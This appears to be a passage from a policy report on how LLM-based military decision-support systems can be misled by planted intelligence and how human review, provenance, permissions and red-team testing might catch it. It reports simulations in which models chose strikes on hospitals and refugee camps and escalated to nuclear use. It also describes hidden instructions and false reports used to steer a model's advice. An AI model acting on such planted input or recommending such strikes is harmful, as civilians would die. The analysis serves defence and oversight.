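Drinkall adapted the same kind of simulation to test which targets models choose. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 were each used in 30 simulations of an air war, ten for each of three regions. In each simulation, one model controlled all six nations, which chose up to three actions on each of 14 turns. The 30 available actions included five strikes on military targets, five on civilian targets such as a hospital or a refugee camp, and five on "dual-use" targets such as a bridge or power station, which serve both civilians and soldiers and can be lawful to attack.

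| Model | Simulations with at least one civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 67% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | about a third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 17% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

Even Llama attacked civilian targets in only a small share of its moves, since six nations could take up to 252 actions in a simulation. But a single deliberate strike on a hospital is still serious. The region of the war made little difference to how often the models attacked civilian targets.

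The choices grew worse as the wars went on. Drinkall gave each civilian or dual-use target an expected number of civilian deaths, based on three past attacks of the same type. The average rose from 16.5 expected deaths per strike in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A decision-support system that revises its plans over several days might drift in the same way, and a single-question test would miss it.

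Half of the menu consisted of strikes, which Drinkall acknowledges may have encouraged aggression. There was no human comparison group, and all three models are now old. The more important limit for questions of deception is that the simulation did not include uncertain information. The menu labelled each target correctly, so any model that attacked the refugee camp had selected an option labelled "refugee camp".

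In the building example, the label is false, so a model that never attacked a civilian target in Drinkall's test could still recommend shelling a house labeled a command post in its data. Training a model to respect the law of war reduces the deliberate choices in the table but does nothing about false labels.

### The nuclear-crisis simulations of 2026

Payne ran 21 games between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, totaling 329 turns. On each turn, the models playing the two leaders assessed the situation, forecast each other's move and simultaneously chose their own. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

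At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack, the kind aimed at a country's heartland. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour most. The median of its highest moves was 175 in games without a deadline and 900 in games with one, on a scale where 450 means a first tactical nuclear strike and 1,000 means all-out war. It lost every game without a deadline and won 75% of those with one. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the scenarios themselves may explain part of the difference. But the direction of the change fits the second row of the table of lies above. When waiting means defeat, a player needs less evidence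 to strike, and an enemy can invent a deadline with one false report.

Payne also built in accidents, which replaced a chosen move with a more aggressive one and occurred in 86% of the games. Only the player who had the accident knew about it, so the opponent could not tell it from a deliberate attack. A forged sign of escalation would present a leader with the same problem, but Payne did not measure how much the accidents changed the course of the games.

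The 95% overstates how readily these models would advise a nuclear strike. The models had to win a game, and some scenarios included a warning that their opportunity might not return. Each game also gave them many chances to use nuclear weapons. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models for single decisions, and each model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers about crises. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions, counting both sides. If each decision independently had a 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include it (1 − 0.98³¹). Repetition alone could therefore explain a good part of the difference, and the pressure of the game presumably explains much of the rest.

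The effect of the rules is clearest with GPT-5.2, because three research teams tested it. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% of its games in Payne's study and almost never in the benchmark. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), it launched in at least 93% of runs. Touchent's models advised a nation in a board game. The nation's leaders expected to win, and their opponent could not retaliate. Launching guaranteed victory, and the prompt mentioned no civilians. But Claude Opus 4.6 never launched when its side was already winning, whereas GPT-5.2 nearly always did. No single rate describes how aggressive a model is, so an army would have to test the model with the instructions and documents its own staff uses.

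### Would false alarms work better on an aggressive model?

In principle, a model that needs less evidence to recommend a strike can be misled with less false data. Suppose one model recommends artillery when its probability estimate exceeds 60% and another when its estimate exceeds 84%, and both start at 31%. One false report that multiplies the odds by four raises the estimate to 64%, which is enough for the first model, while the second needs two such reports.

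An enemy gains from a false alarm only if the response hurts the side that responds. A brigade with a real headquarters in a town does not want more shelling there, but it gains if the shells hit civilians, expose the attacker's guns or start a fight with somebody else. A third country that wants two rivals to fight has a simpler reason to make both nervous.

The closest available test comes from Jensen and colleagues, who work at the think tank CSIS and at Scale AI, which makes Donovan. They gave eight models 76 crisis scenarios, with and without added sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike. The additions increased the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM, and had no significant effect on the other five models. The share varied more with the country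 the model advised, averaging 10% for the United States and 31% for North Korea.

An alarming sentence had a small effect on some models and no measurable effect on most. It is only a rough substitute for a false alarm, because it stated a danger without evidence, also mentioned the nuclear option, and left the reported events unchanged. A forged radar track or intercepted order might have a larger effect.

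Some evidence suggests that language models tend toward restraint. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, gave six models the material from four crisis exercises that American students had already played. The models most often justified their choices with stability and de-escalation, and rarely reasoned in openly adversarial terms. They chose the same action as the students in 25 to 54% of first-round decisions and 16 to 33% of second-round decisions.

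All six models still chose harsher actions in the second round than in the first, as the students tended to. The published prompt asks for both rounds in one answer, while the students discussed the results of the first round before starting the second. So the models may have written a story of rising tension without reacting to any event. The models' peaceful explanations are also weak evidence about their choices, since a model can describe a sanction or a naval deployment as a way to preserve stability.

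An enemy could still exploit a model that tends to recommend waiting. Faking an attack is less likely to make it recommend force, but it may take less false data to make the model treat a real attack as an exercise.

Other results suggest that models are too inconsistent to have a fixed tendency that an enemy could exploit. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times. On average, a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the crisis questions, and for 24% it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek mixed the two for 42% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro for 13%.

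Touchent found that the language a model reasoned in could matter as much as the situation. In the scenario where its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. When Touchent kept the prompt in English and told the model which language to reason in, the model launched in 93% of runs when reasoning in English and 37% when reasoning in Japanese. Five other models launched in most runs in every language. An enemy who does not know the staff's prompt therefore cannot predict a deception's effect by testing it on a private copy of the model.

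Inconsistent recommendations make a single deception less reliable, but they do not make the advice safer. If the same false alarm produces a recommendation to strike in one run out of five, an enemy who can easily repeat it may only have to keep doing so until the system recommends a strike. The staff could run each question several times and treat disagreement as a sign that the decision is close. This would reveal that the recommendation is unstable, but not that the report is false, because every run would use the same report.

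## Whether human review catches the error

The usual assurance about AI decision-support systems is that a human makes the final decision. In the case of the two-storey building, an officer receives a recommendation to use artillery and must approve or reject it. The officer can stop a strike based on a false report only if something on the screen, or something the officer already knows, reveals that the report is false.

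### What the reviewer sees

Suppose the screen shows a one-paragraph summary, a list of options with artillery at the top, a confidence figure of 88%, and links to the three reports that mention the visiting general.

| On the screen | Error the officer can catch | Error that stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | A claim that contradicts what the officer knows | A report that the model left out |
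| Ranked options | An option that is plainly unlawful or absurd | A better option that the model never listed |
| Confidence figure | A close decision that sounds settled in the prose | Three reports counted as independent although they repeat one story |
| Links to records | A source that the model invented or misquoted | A real record of a planted report |

Palantir and Scale AI both advertise links to source records. If the model made up the informant's report, the link leads nowhere or to a record about something else, and the officer finds out within seconds. If the brigade fed the story to the informant, the link opens a genuine report by an intelligence officer that describes a general who visits at night. Checking the link then confirms that the model copied the report correctly, but not that the general exists.

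*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reported that, in civilian experiments, clickable sources made people rely less on a model's wrong answers and more on its right ones, whereas explanations made them rely more on both. Sources presumably help because readers can see when a page does not support the answer. A planted report does support the wrong answer, so a link to it might increase an officer's trust in that answer, as an explanation would.

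Showing reviewers more information can also make them less accurate. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) measured how human raters performed when the model assisting them was wrong. When raters saw the model's evidence, reasoning and judgements, their odds of choosing the correct label were about 54% lower than when they worked alone. When they also saw the model's confidence, their odds were 47% lower. When the researchers withheld the judgements, the remaining drop was small enough that it could have been due to chance. An officer might therefore do better to read the three reports before seeing the words "probable command post".

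An AI-generated plan is harder for people to check than an image label. In *Fighting with Data* (2026), a US Army War College monograph, Pfaff points out that operators can look at a picture to see whether an image detector has found a tank, but cannot know in advance whether a plan will work. They therefore trust the plan to the extent that it matches their experience, which can reinforce their biases. Such a review would have been unlikely to expose General Patton's fictitious army in south-east England, because the Germans already expected a landing near Calais.

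### Wrong advice in experiments

Automation bias can lead a person to follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or to fail to act because the machine raised no alert (an error of omission). A hidden instruction that removes a real command post from a summary would exploit the second kind of error, since the officer reading the summary has nothing to reject.

The most relevant recent military experiment covers only errors of commission. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile by comparing its wings and tail with a guide. They then received advice,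 which the researchers attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Whether the advice was correct was random. These are the results for the easier trials with AI advice:

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to the wrong answer on AI advice, share of trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, estimated only for trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between participants | 8.3% | 18.2% |
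| Did not switch when the advice was correct, share of trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The 8.3% is the more useful figure for the cadets, because correct advice cannot mislead anyone. The last row, which Kahn and colleagues interpret as distrust of algorithms, probably overstates that distrust, because the count seems to include trials in which the correct advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. Each cadet had five easier trials, and about 44% of all trials came with AI advice. That implies about 520 easier trials with advice, almost exactly the number in the table.

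The cadets switched in 8.5% of cases when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference. Giving more weight to a well-tested adviser is sensible as long as past testing predicts the quality of the advice, but it does not protect against a planted report, which thoroughly tested software can process without malfunctioning.

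Military training may explain the cadets' advantage, but the experiment cannot prove it because the two groups took the test three years apart. The cadets were also students who volunteered for a little course credit, not officers in a war. More importantly, the advice was a single identification, and in the easier trials participants could refute it using only the picture and the guide. An officer reading an LLM's summary of a dozen documents about the building has no such guide to check it against.

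*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) comes closer to the problem of planted data, although its participants were civilians. The researchers put misinformation into a language model's responses and measured how much it influenced participants' final answers. Those who resisted the misinformation best tended to read the task carefully at the start and to work more independently after verifying the model's response. Those who relied on it most kept returning to the model's responses. No public experiment appears to have given serving officers an LLM's summary of partly planted intelligence and counted how often they noticed the planted material.

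Professional reviewers may be more careful than most experiments suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that much of the evidence for automation bias came from paid online participants judging matters they had no stake in, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing realistic tasks from their own field found much weaker evidence of the bias, or none.

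However, expertise may not keep people from trusting a nearly always accurate system too much. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems of varying accuracy. Officers who have seen the software handle many genuine reports correctly may be poorly prepared to notice a report planted by an adversary.

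### Thirteen thousand targets in 38 days

Checking also takes time. US Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters responsible for the Middle East, began Operation Epic Fury on 28 February 2026. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) reports more than 13,000 targets struck by 6 April. Defence Industry Europe's *Operation Epic Fury* quotes General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, describing this period as 38 days of major combat.

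13,000 ÷ 38 ≈ 342 targets a day

(24 × 60) ÷ 342 ≈ 4.2 minutes

Across the whole force, that is about one target every four minutes, day and night. This rate does not measure how long an officer had to check each target, because many people review targets at the same time, and for fixed sites such as bases much of the work happens years before a war.

The average also hides large differences between days and between targets. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026) gives about 6,000 targets for the first 13 days, or 462 a day, which leaves about 280 a day for the other 25. According to Shafaq News' *US hits 13K+ targets Epic Fury operation against Iran* (2026), 4,000 of the 13,000 were dynamic targets, meaning that forces engaged them in real time. Reviewers have to check a moving missile launcher before it disappears, but they can take longer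 over a base on a target list.

The time available for each target depends on how many people do the checking:

average review time = reviewers × hours each works per day ÷ targets per day

If 20 reviewers each worked a 12-hour day, they could spend 42 minutes on each of 342 targets. With 200 reviewers, they could spend seven hours on each. The number of reviewers in Epic Fury does not appear to be public, so nobody outside the military can calculate how much time they had per target.

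The number 20 comes from a well-known claim about Maven. Kahn and colleagues report that the XVIII Airborne Corps, using Maven with 20 people, matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had needed more than 2,000. Pfaff, citing the same 2024 CSET report, writes only that the earlier work required "significantly more people".

Neither version shows how many of the 2,000 checked evidence and how many copied it from one system to another. Pfaff says that after the change, people no longer assemble the picture and only interpret it. But people who assemble the picture may notice errors even when reviewing is not their job. A clerk plotting the building on a map, for example, might notice a playground in the yard. As an invented example, if each such person had an independent 5% chance of noticing an error, the chance that at least one would notice it would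 be about 40% with ten people (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and about 10% with two. If all ten consult the same wrong database entry, their chances are not independent, and they may do no better than one person.

At this scale, even a good review lets some errors through. If 1% of the 13,000 targets had been based on a wrong record and reviewers had caught nine out of ten of those, they would have missed 13.

### The school in Minab

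On the first morning of the war, a Tomahawk missile hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that at least 175 people died, including scores of young children. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported that a military investigation had preliminarily found the United States responsible. American forces were attacking a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard base, and CENTCOM officers had created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA).

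The strike is a test case for how bad data passes review, though there is no sign that Iran planted the data. The school building was once part of the base but, according to Just Security, became separate sometime between 2013 and 2016. A fence went up, watchtowers came down, and the site gained three public entrances, a sports field and blue and pink walls. The school also had an online presence for years. The DIA's entry still described the building as part of a military installation, and officers reportedly used the entry without checking it against current images.

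Several people and systems had a chance to catch the error:

- **An analyst's note.** In 2019, an analyst recorded that the site had changed. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, says that the system holding the note did not communicate with the targeting database.
- **Revalidation.** The military reviewed its target list repeatedly over the years and kept the school on it, as Senator Tim Kaine complained in a letter to the defence secretary (Kaine (2026)).
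- **Alerts about old data.** The software used to prepare targets contained warnings to verify outdated intelligence again, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a CNN report, cites anonymous sources who say that senior commanders bypassed these warnings for "expediency".
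- **The last look.** Reviewers would normally have gone over the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike, according to Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. They could have asked for software to compare old and new satellite images, but it is unclear whether anyone did.

Public discussion often merges two of these warnings. The analyst's note was about this particular building, and the people who approved the strike may never have seen it. The alerts were about the age of the data. If CNN's sources are right, commanders knew that some of their intelligence was years old and chose to accept the risk. Automation bias does not describe that decision well, since they went ahead despite the software's warnings.

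Less is known about AI's role. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. The Decoder writes that Anthropic's model Claude, working inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, the version of the New York Times account carried by Oman Observer, describes a smaller role, in which Claude helps identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. Officials told the Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error.

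Albergotti's sources also blame people, and say the compound had probably been on a target list that the United States compiled over decades. That would explain where the wrong entry came from, but not what happened to it in February. Maven might have moved the compound up the list, repeated the old label in a summary, or only displayed it. CENTCOM declined to comment on whether AI had a role.

The investigation might settle this, but the military does not appear to have released it as of early December. Cohen cites lawmakers who say an officer from outside CENTCOM submitted a first version in April. By early July, the Pentagon had not ordered the full DIA review that normally follows such a strike, and one official told CNN that the investigation was meant to replace that review. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg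 report that publication would not come until after the 3 November elections.

An officer who followed a link from the target to its source would presumably have found a genuine DIA entry that labelled the building military. Finding the error required evidence from outside the database, such as a recent photograph or a search for the school's name.

A planted report would be harder to catch than the Minab entry in two respects. The Minab entry was old, and software can flag old entries, but the brigade's story about the general would carry a current date and pass that check. The school had also stood in plain view for a decade, which left far more evidence against the entry than there would be for a building whose true use the enemy is trying to hide.

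### Approval and control

On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission in Congress held a hearing on the gap between approving a strike and controlling it. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn told lawmakers, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Mysyshyn argued that the person who approves a strike often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation, and cited Ukraine, where AI has shortened some decisions from hours to minutes. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA warned that this speed makes it hard to determine afterwards whether anyone exercised judgement.

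Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, asked lawmakers to consider not only how autonomous a system is, but also how it fails in a particular setting and whether anyone can audit its decisions later. Small changes in a statistical system's inputs can produce very different outputs, and if the system is complex, it may be impossible to reconstruct why it recommended something. The hearing produced informed opinion and no new measurements. But the question about auditing applies directly to the case of the building, because an investigator who cannot tell which report led to the recommendation may never discover that the enemy planted the report.

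Outsiders can establish little about early strikes that used Maven. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis published by the monitoring group Airwars, recounts an American attack during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Maven's image recognition detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in the attack. It killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. The software was right that there was a vehicle, but a human had to judge during the raid whether its passengers were fighters.

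Shabibi's analysis mainly concerns Somalia, where the military introduced Maven in December 2017. It finds that civilian harm increased and finds no evidence that Maven reduced it. This counts against the claim that better software automatically makes strikes more precise, but it is weak evidence that Maven caused the increase. The number of strikes that Maven assisted is classified, so nobody outside the military can compare strikes with and without it. The Trump administration had also loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia earlier in 2017, which could alone have increased civilian harm.

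Maven at that time found objects in drone video and had no LLM. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that criticisms of one type of military system often do not apply to another. The Somali record is a good example, because it provides little evidence of how well officers review a written summary.

### The case for more machine checking

Albergotti argues that more AI might have saved the school in Minab. Satellite images showed the new walls and entrance, and Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. Software could compare old and new images of every site on a list of thousands, search for each address in Persian, and flag any site with a new playground. A human staff could not do that for 13,000 targets in 38 days. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who founded Project Maven, told Albergotti that finding the right balance between humans and machines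 would be a crucial part of training, but he also saw a risk of "short-circuiting critical human review".

People have also made grave errors by overruling a machine. In 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, substituted its own wrong judgement. The 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade also happened without AI. A fair test of a decision-support system would compare it with staffs working without one, and no public study appears to have done this for strikes.

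The argument for more checking is strongest for honest mistakes like the one in Minab, where the true information was public and nobody was trying to hide it. When an enemy is trying to deceive, the extra sources must also be checked, because the search that found the school in Iranian business listings would also find a false listing. An enemy could register a command post as a school in an afternoon, and a system that accepted every such listing would spare the command post. But if users ignored the listings for that reason, they would lose the evidence that could have protected the children in Minab.

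## Source tracking, restricted permissions, testing and rules

Provenance is the record of where a piece of information came from and what people and software have done to it since. For example, a school's entry in a business directory is better evidence if military staff can find out who added it and when. Provenance, limits on what a model may do, and a second check of the target by other means give some protection whichever attack the enemy uses, because none of them requires anyone to spot a false sentence just by reading it.

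### From the informant to the recommendation

A useful record starts when someone collects the information and continues until the commander decides. The table follows the planted story that the general visits the two-storey building.

| Stage | What to record | In the story of the general |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Who or what observed the event, when, where and how | The informant heard about the visits and did not see them |
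| Transfer | Each person, network or company that passed the report on | An intelligence officer, then the reporting system |
| Conversion | Each translation, extraction or summary, the software version, and a link to the original | A model translated the officer's notes |
| Combination | The earlier records that each new text draws on | The daily summary uses the informant's report and a GDELT record |
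| Recommendation | The question, the passages the model received, the model version, the options and the person who approved one | Artillery ranked first on the strength of three reports |

AI News reported that Palantir's AIP keeps a secure record of what operators and AI do on the platform. That record would cover the later stages of the data's history, but not what happened before the data arrived. The unit, ally or company that supplied the data has to provide that part.

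Software can use these links to trace each report back to its earliest recorded source and warn the officer when two reports lead to the same source. In this case, the GDELT record leads to a news article, which repeats the post by the informant's cousin, so the software would count the record and the post as one source. It would still count the informant as a separate source, because the informant told the cousin the story in person and no system recorded the conversation.

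Counting two sources instead of three lowers the estimate from 88% to 64%. That is still too high for one story, but it is below the 84% at which artillery becomes the better option, so even this incomplete record would prevent the strike. A stricter rule that treats any post of unknown origin as a possible copy would give the right answer here, but it would also discount posts from residents who really had seen something.

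The record should also point to the original data, where investigators found the evidence of forgery in both the false warship tracks and Olympic Destroyer. If the headquarters keeps only a line of text, nobody can check the original data later.

Staff can also follow the links from a source to everything that used it. If they learn that the brigade controls the informant, they can find every summary and recommendation that used the informant's reports. Without the links, they might delete the original report but leave its claims in a dozen summaries.

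Secrecy makes it harder to track sources. An ally may remove everything that could identify a source before sharing a report, which also removes the evidence that two reports came from the same person. One remedy is to give each source a fixed code that doesn't reveal a name, but a recipient who collects enough reports under one code may still work out who the source is.

### What a digital signature proves

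A digital signature reveals whether a record has been tampered with. The sender's software calculates a short fingerprint of the record and combines it with a secret key to produce the signature. The recipient checks the signature with a matching public key. The check fails if anyone has changed even a single character of the record.

A valid signature therefore shows that someone with the secret key signed this exact file. If an intruder altered an old, signed report that identified the building as a school, checking the signature would reveal the change, unless the intruder had also stolen the key. A valid signature does not show that the report is true. A drone's camera can sign a picture of an inflatable tank, and an intelligence officer can sign an accurate account of a double agent's lies.

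Ships' AIS broadcasts carry no signatures. If they did, an outsider would have needed HMS Defender's key to fake a voyage for it. But the four tankers that broadcast false positions in the Black Sea could have signed those positions themselves. The outdated Defense Intelligence Agency entry behind the strike on the school in Minab would also have passed a signature check, because the agency had written it.

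### What the model may read and do

AIP's administrators can restrict what a model reads and does. According to AI News, the software also tags data with classification markings and limits the model according to the user's role, permissions and need to know. A hidden instruction to reveal a secret file fails when the model has no access to that file.

These markings were designed to protect secrets, and they do little to stop false information from reaching the model. The cousin's post is unclassified, so every user and every model may read it. To limit its influence, the headquarters would need a second marking for how far it trusts the data. In the 1970s, the computer scientist Kenneth Biba worked out strict rules of this kind, under which a trusted process may not read less trusted data. Applied to intelligence, such rules would exclude most information from the enemy's town. A milder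 version would let the model read the post but label any recommendation that depends on it, so that the officer sees "rests on unverified public reporting" next to the artillery option.

Public descriptions of AIP do not specify which actions military customers allow. One sensible division would depend on how hard a mistake is to undo:

| Action | What a planted report might cause | Possible control |
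|---|---|---|
| Search records, draft text | A misleading draft | Keep a log |
| Redirect a drone | Nobody is watching the real command post | The drone's operator approves |
| Block a network address | The staff loses its own map server | Automatic for a few minutes, then a person confirms |
| Change a record or send it to an ally | The error spreads | The owner of the data approves |
| Issue a fire order or start a cyberattack | Civilian deaths, or an attack on the wrong country | The commander approves after someone has checked the evidence outside the system |

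Separate approval works best against hidden instructions, which are meant to make a model do something nobody asked for. It is weaker against a false report, because the commander then approves an authorised action based on false information. Keeping instructions apart from data has the same weakness. Each extra approval also takes time, and people who have to approve hundreds of minor requests may stop reading them.

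### A second method of collection

The most direct protection against a false report is evidence that the enemy would have had to fake separately. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that the Pentagon's targeting doctrine already calls for positive identification of a target, an estimate of harm to civilians and a legal review before a commander approves a strike. But identification adds little if it relies on the same database entry as the system's recommendation.

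Suppose the three reports have led the staff to estimate an 88% chance that the building is a command post, and a drone with a thermal camera could fly over it at night. The heat pattern looks like a command post 80% of the time when the building is one, and 20% of the time when it is not. A match raises the estimate to 97%, while a mismatch lowers it to 64% and the staff keeps watching.

The flight prevents the strike four times out of five if the building is a family's house, and wrongly prevents it one time in five if the building is a command post. With the values used earlier for a good strike, a bad strike and another day of watching, and if 88% is a fair estimate, waiting for the flight raises the expected value from 3.84 to 6.58. The flight is therefore worth making as long as the delay itself lowers the expected value by less than about 2.7 points. An ordinary night's delay might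 lower it by less than that, but the delay could lower it by far more if the command post is about to direct an attack.

All of this assumes the brigade has not prepared for the flight. Two kinds of sensor are not independent if one deception fools both, as Patton's fictitious army did. If a staff always sends the same drone, the enemy learns what to fake. A check is more reliable if it uses a method the enemy did not expect or data that already exists, as Bergman did when he compared the warships' reported positions with archived satellite images.

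### The Army's memo on its own platform

In 2025, the US Army found many such controls missing from a prototype of Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a platform that connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. Anduril leads the project under a $100 million contract, with Palantir, Microsoft and smaller companies as partners.

Gabriele Chiulli, the Army official responsible for authorising the prototype, signed an internal memo about it on 5 September 2025. BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025), a Reuters report, gives its main findings. Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, regardless of clearance or need. The system did not log what users did. It also ran third-party applications that the Army had not assessed. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than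 200 vulnerabilities awaiting assessment. Chiulli concluded that an adversary could probably gain lasting access without detection, and that the Army should treat the system as "very high risk".

Such a system would make it unusually easy for an enemy to influence advice. One stolen account would give access to all the data, and without logs, investigators might never learn which record the intruder had changed. In the memo, quoted in Pomerleau's *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, Chiulli partly attributed the problems to the Army's "rush to get capabilities into the system" without real oversight.

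Anduril replied that the memo was out of date and that normal development had already dealt with the problems. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the memo was part of a process for sorting and reducing such risks. The memo and these replies can all be accurate, because a sound platform can host unsafe applications and engineers can fix a prototype quickly. The memo describes an early version, so it is poor evidence about the system in use a year later.

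By August 2026, NGC2 combined more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that the Army now scans each application's code before it enters the system and keeps scanning it afterwards. Army Cyber Command has also assessed the platform's defences during tests. In one recent test, monitoring software detected that an application was behaving unusually and quarantined it while investigators looked for a compromise. This account comes from officials who had invited reporters to watch, and it does not include the investigators' findings.

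The fixes protect the software from intruders, but an honest officer could still enter the story about the general into a perfectly secure application. Kane and Chaudhry distinguish security accreditation, which establishes whether a program endangers the network that hosts it, from capability evaluation, which establishes whether the program gives good answers and how it fails. They would speed up accreditation for models that change every few months, but keep evaluation separate and compulsory.

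### SABER, and the missing results for language models

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, runs a programme called Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) to attack military AI under realistic conditions. It aims to build an exemplary "red team", a group that plays the enemy. DARPA says that researchers have usually tested data poisoning and similar attacks in controlled settings, and that the risks on a real battlefield "remain largely unknown".

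SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, an interview with the programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, describes a roughly two-year plan. After four months of preparation, the red team spends nine months attacking unmanned ground vehicles in four exercises, refining its methods after each. It then repeats the process with drones and writes down what it has learned.

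Bastian mainly argues that testers have concentrated too much on the model. An attacker can also manipulate the surroundings, the sensors and the data links between them. The same argument applies to a headquarters, where the enemy's trucks, the object detector and the search step all affect what the LLM reads. But SABER concentrates on older kinds of machine learning in vehicles and drones, partly because industry is already testing language models. Its results, when DARPA publishes them, will therefore provide little evidence about whether an LLM treats a planted report as true.

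No red-team results for a language model in military intelligence or planning appear to be public. *Cybersecurity Challenges and Mitigations for LLMs in DoD Applications* (Yorkman and Reith, 2025), a survey from the Air Force Institute of Technology, covers data poisoning and manipulated prompts. It recommends measures such as checking training data and monitoring outputs, but warns that monitoring may be too slow or inaccurate in a critical mission. The survey summarises other people's research and includes no tests of a military model.

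The latest public accuracy figures for Maven date from 2024, when it correctly identified 60% of objects in evaluations by the XVIII Airborne Corps, compared with 84% for human analysts. Kane and Chaudhry, who cite these figures, say outsiders cannot tell whether the gap has since closed. The figures are for image recognition with no enemy trying to deceive the system, so they don't measure how an LLM handles a false report.

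### What a useful test would measure

A useful test would start with realistic scenarios in two versions that differ only in the planted material. All the true reports would stay in place, unlike in WARBENCH. Since models often give different answers to the same question, testers would have to run each version several times. They could then calculate

effect of the attack = harmful advice with planted data − harmful advice without it

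where both terms are shares of all runs. If a system recommends shelling a civilian building in 4% of normal runs and 29% of runs with planted reports, the attack accounts for 25 percentage points. The other 4% is the system's own error rate.

Testers should also measure the resources an attack requires. A result such as "the advice changed in 29% of runs" means little unless readers know whether the attack took one free social media account or a double agent and ten trucks. Testers should report the hours of work, as Park and colleagues did for their false articles, along with the access, the number of documents and the number of attempts. They should also show how the effect grows as the attacker uses more resources.

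Finally, serving officers should review the recommendations at the speed of a real operation, without knowing which scenarios contain planted data. If they reject 40% of the harmful recommendations in both versions, the attack's effect on decisions falls from 25 to 15 percentage points. The test also has to measure how long officers take and how often they reject good advice, since a team that rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

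The number of scenarios limits what even a perfect result can prove. If planted data changes none of 100 independent recommendations, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 scenarios without a failure, which is practical in automated tests but too many for officers to work through. Testers could run thousands of scenarios without people, then give officers a sample of those in which the advice changed.

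Kane and Chaudhry propose similar tests. They would compare the system's accuracy with that of human analysts on classified data, attack it with prompt injection, study how closely operators check its advice, and repeat the tests whenever the model changes. They want independent centres to do this because the Pentagon now relies on vendors to assess their own products. The attacks should also include false reports without hidden instructions, which a test for prompt injection does not cover.

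### Why the weapons directive leaves out advice

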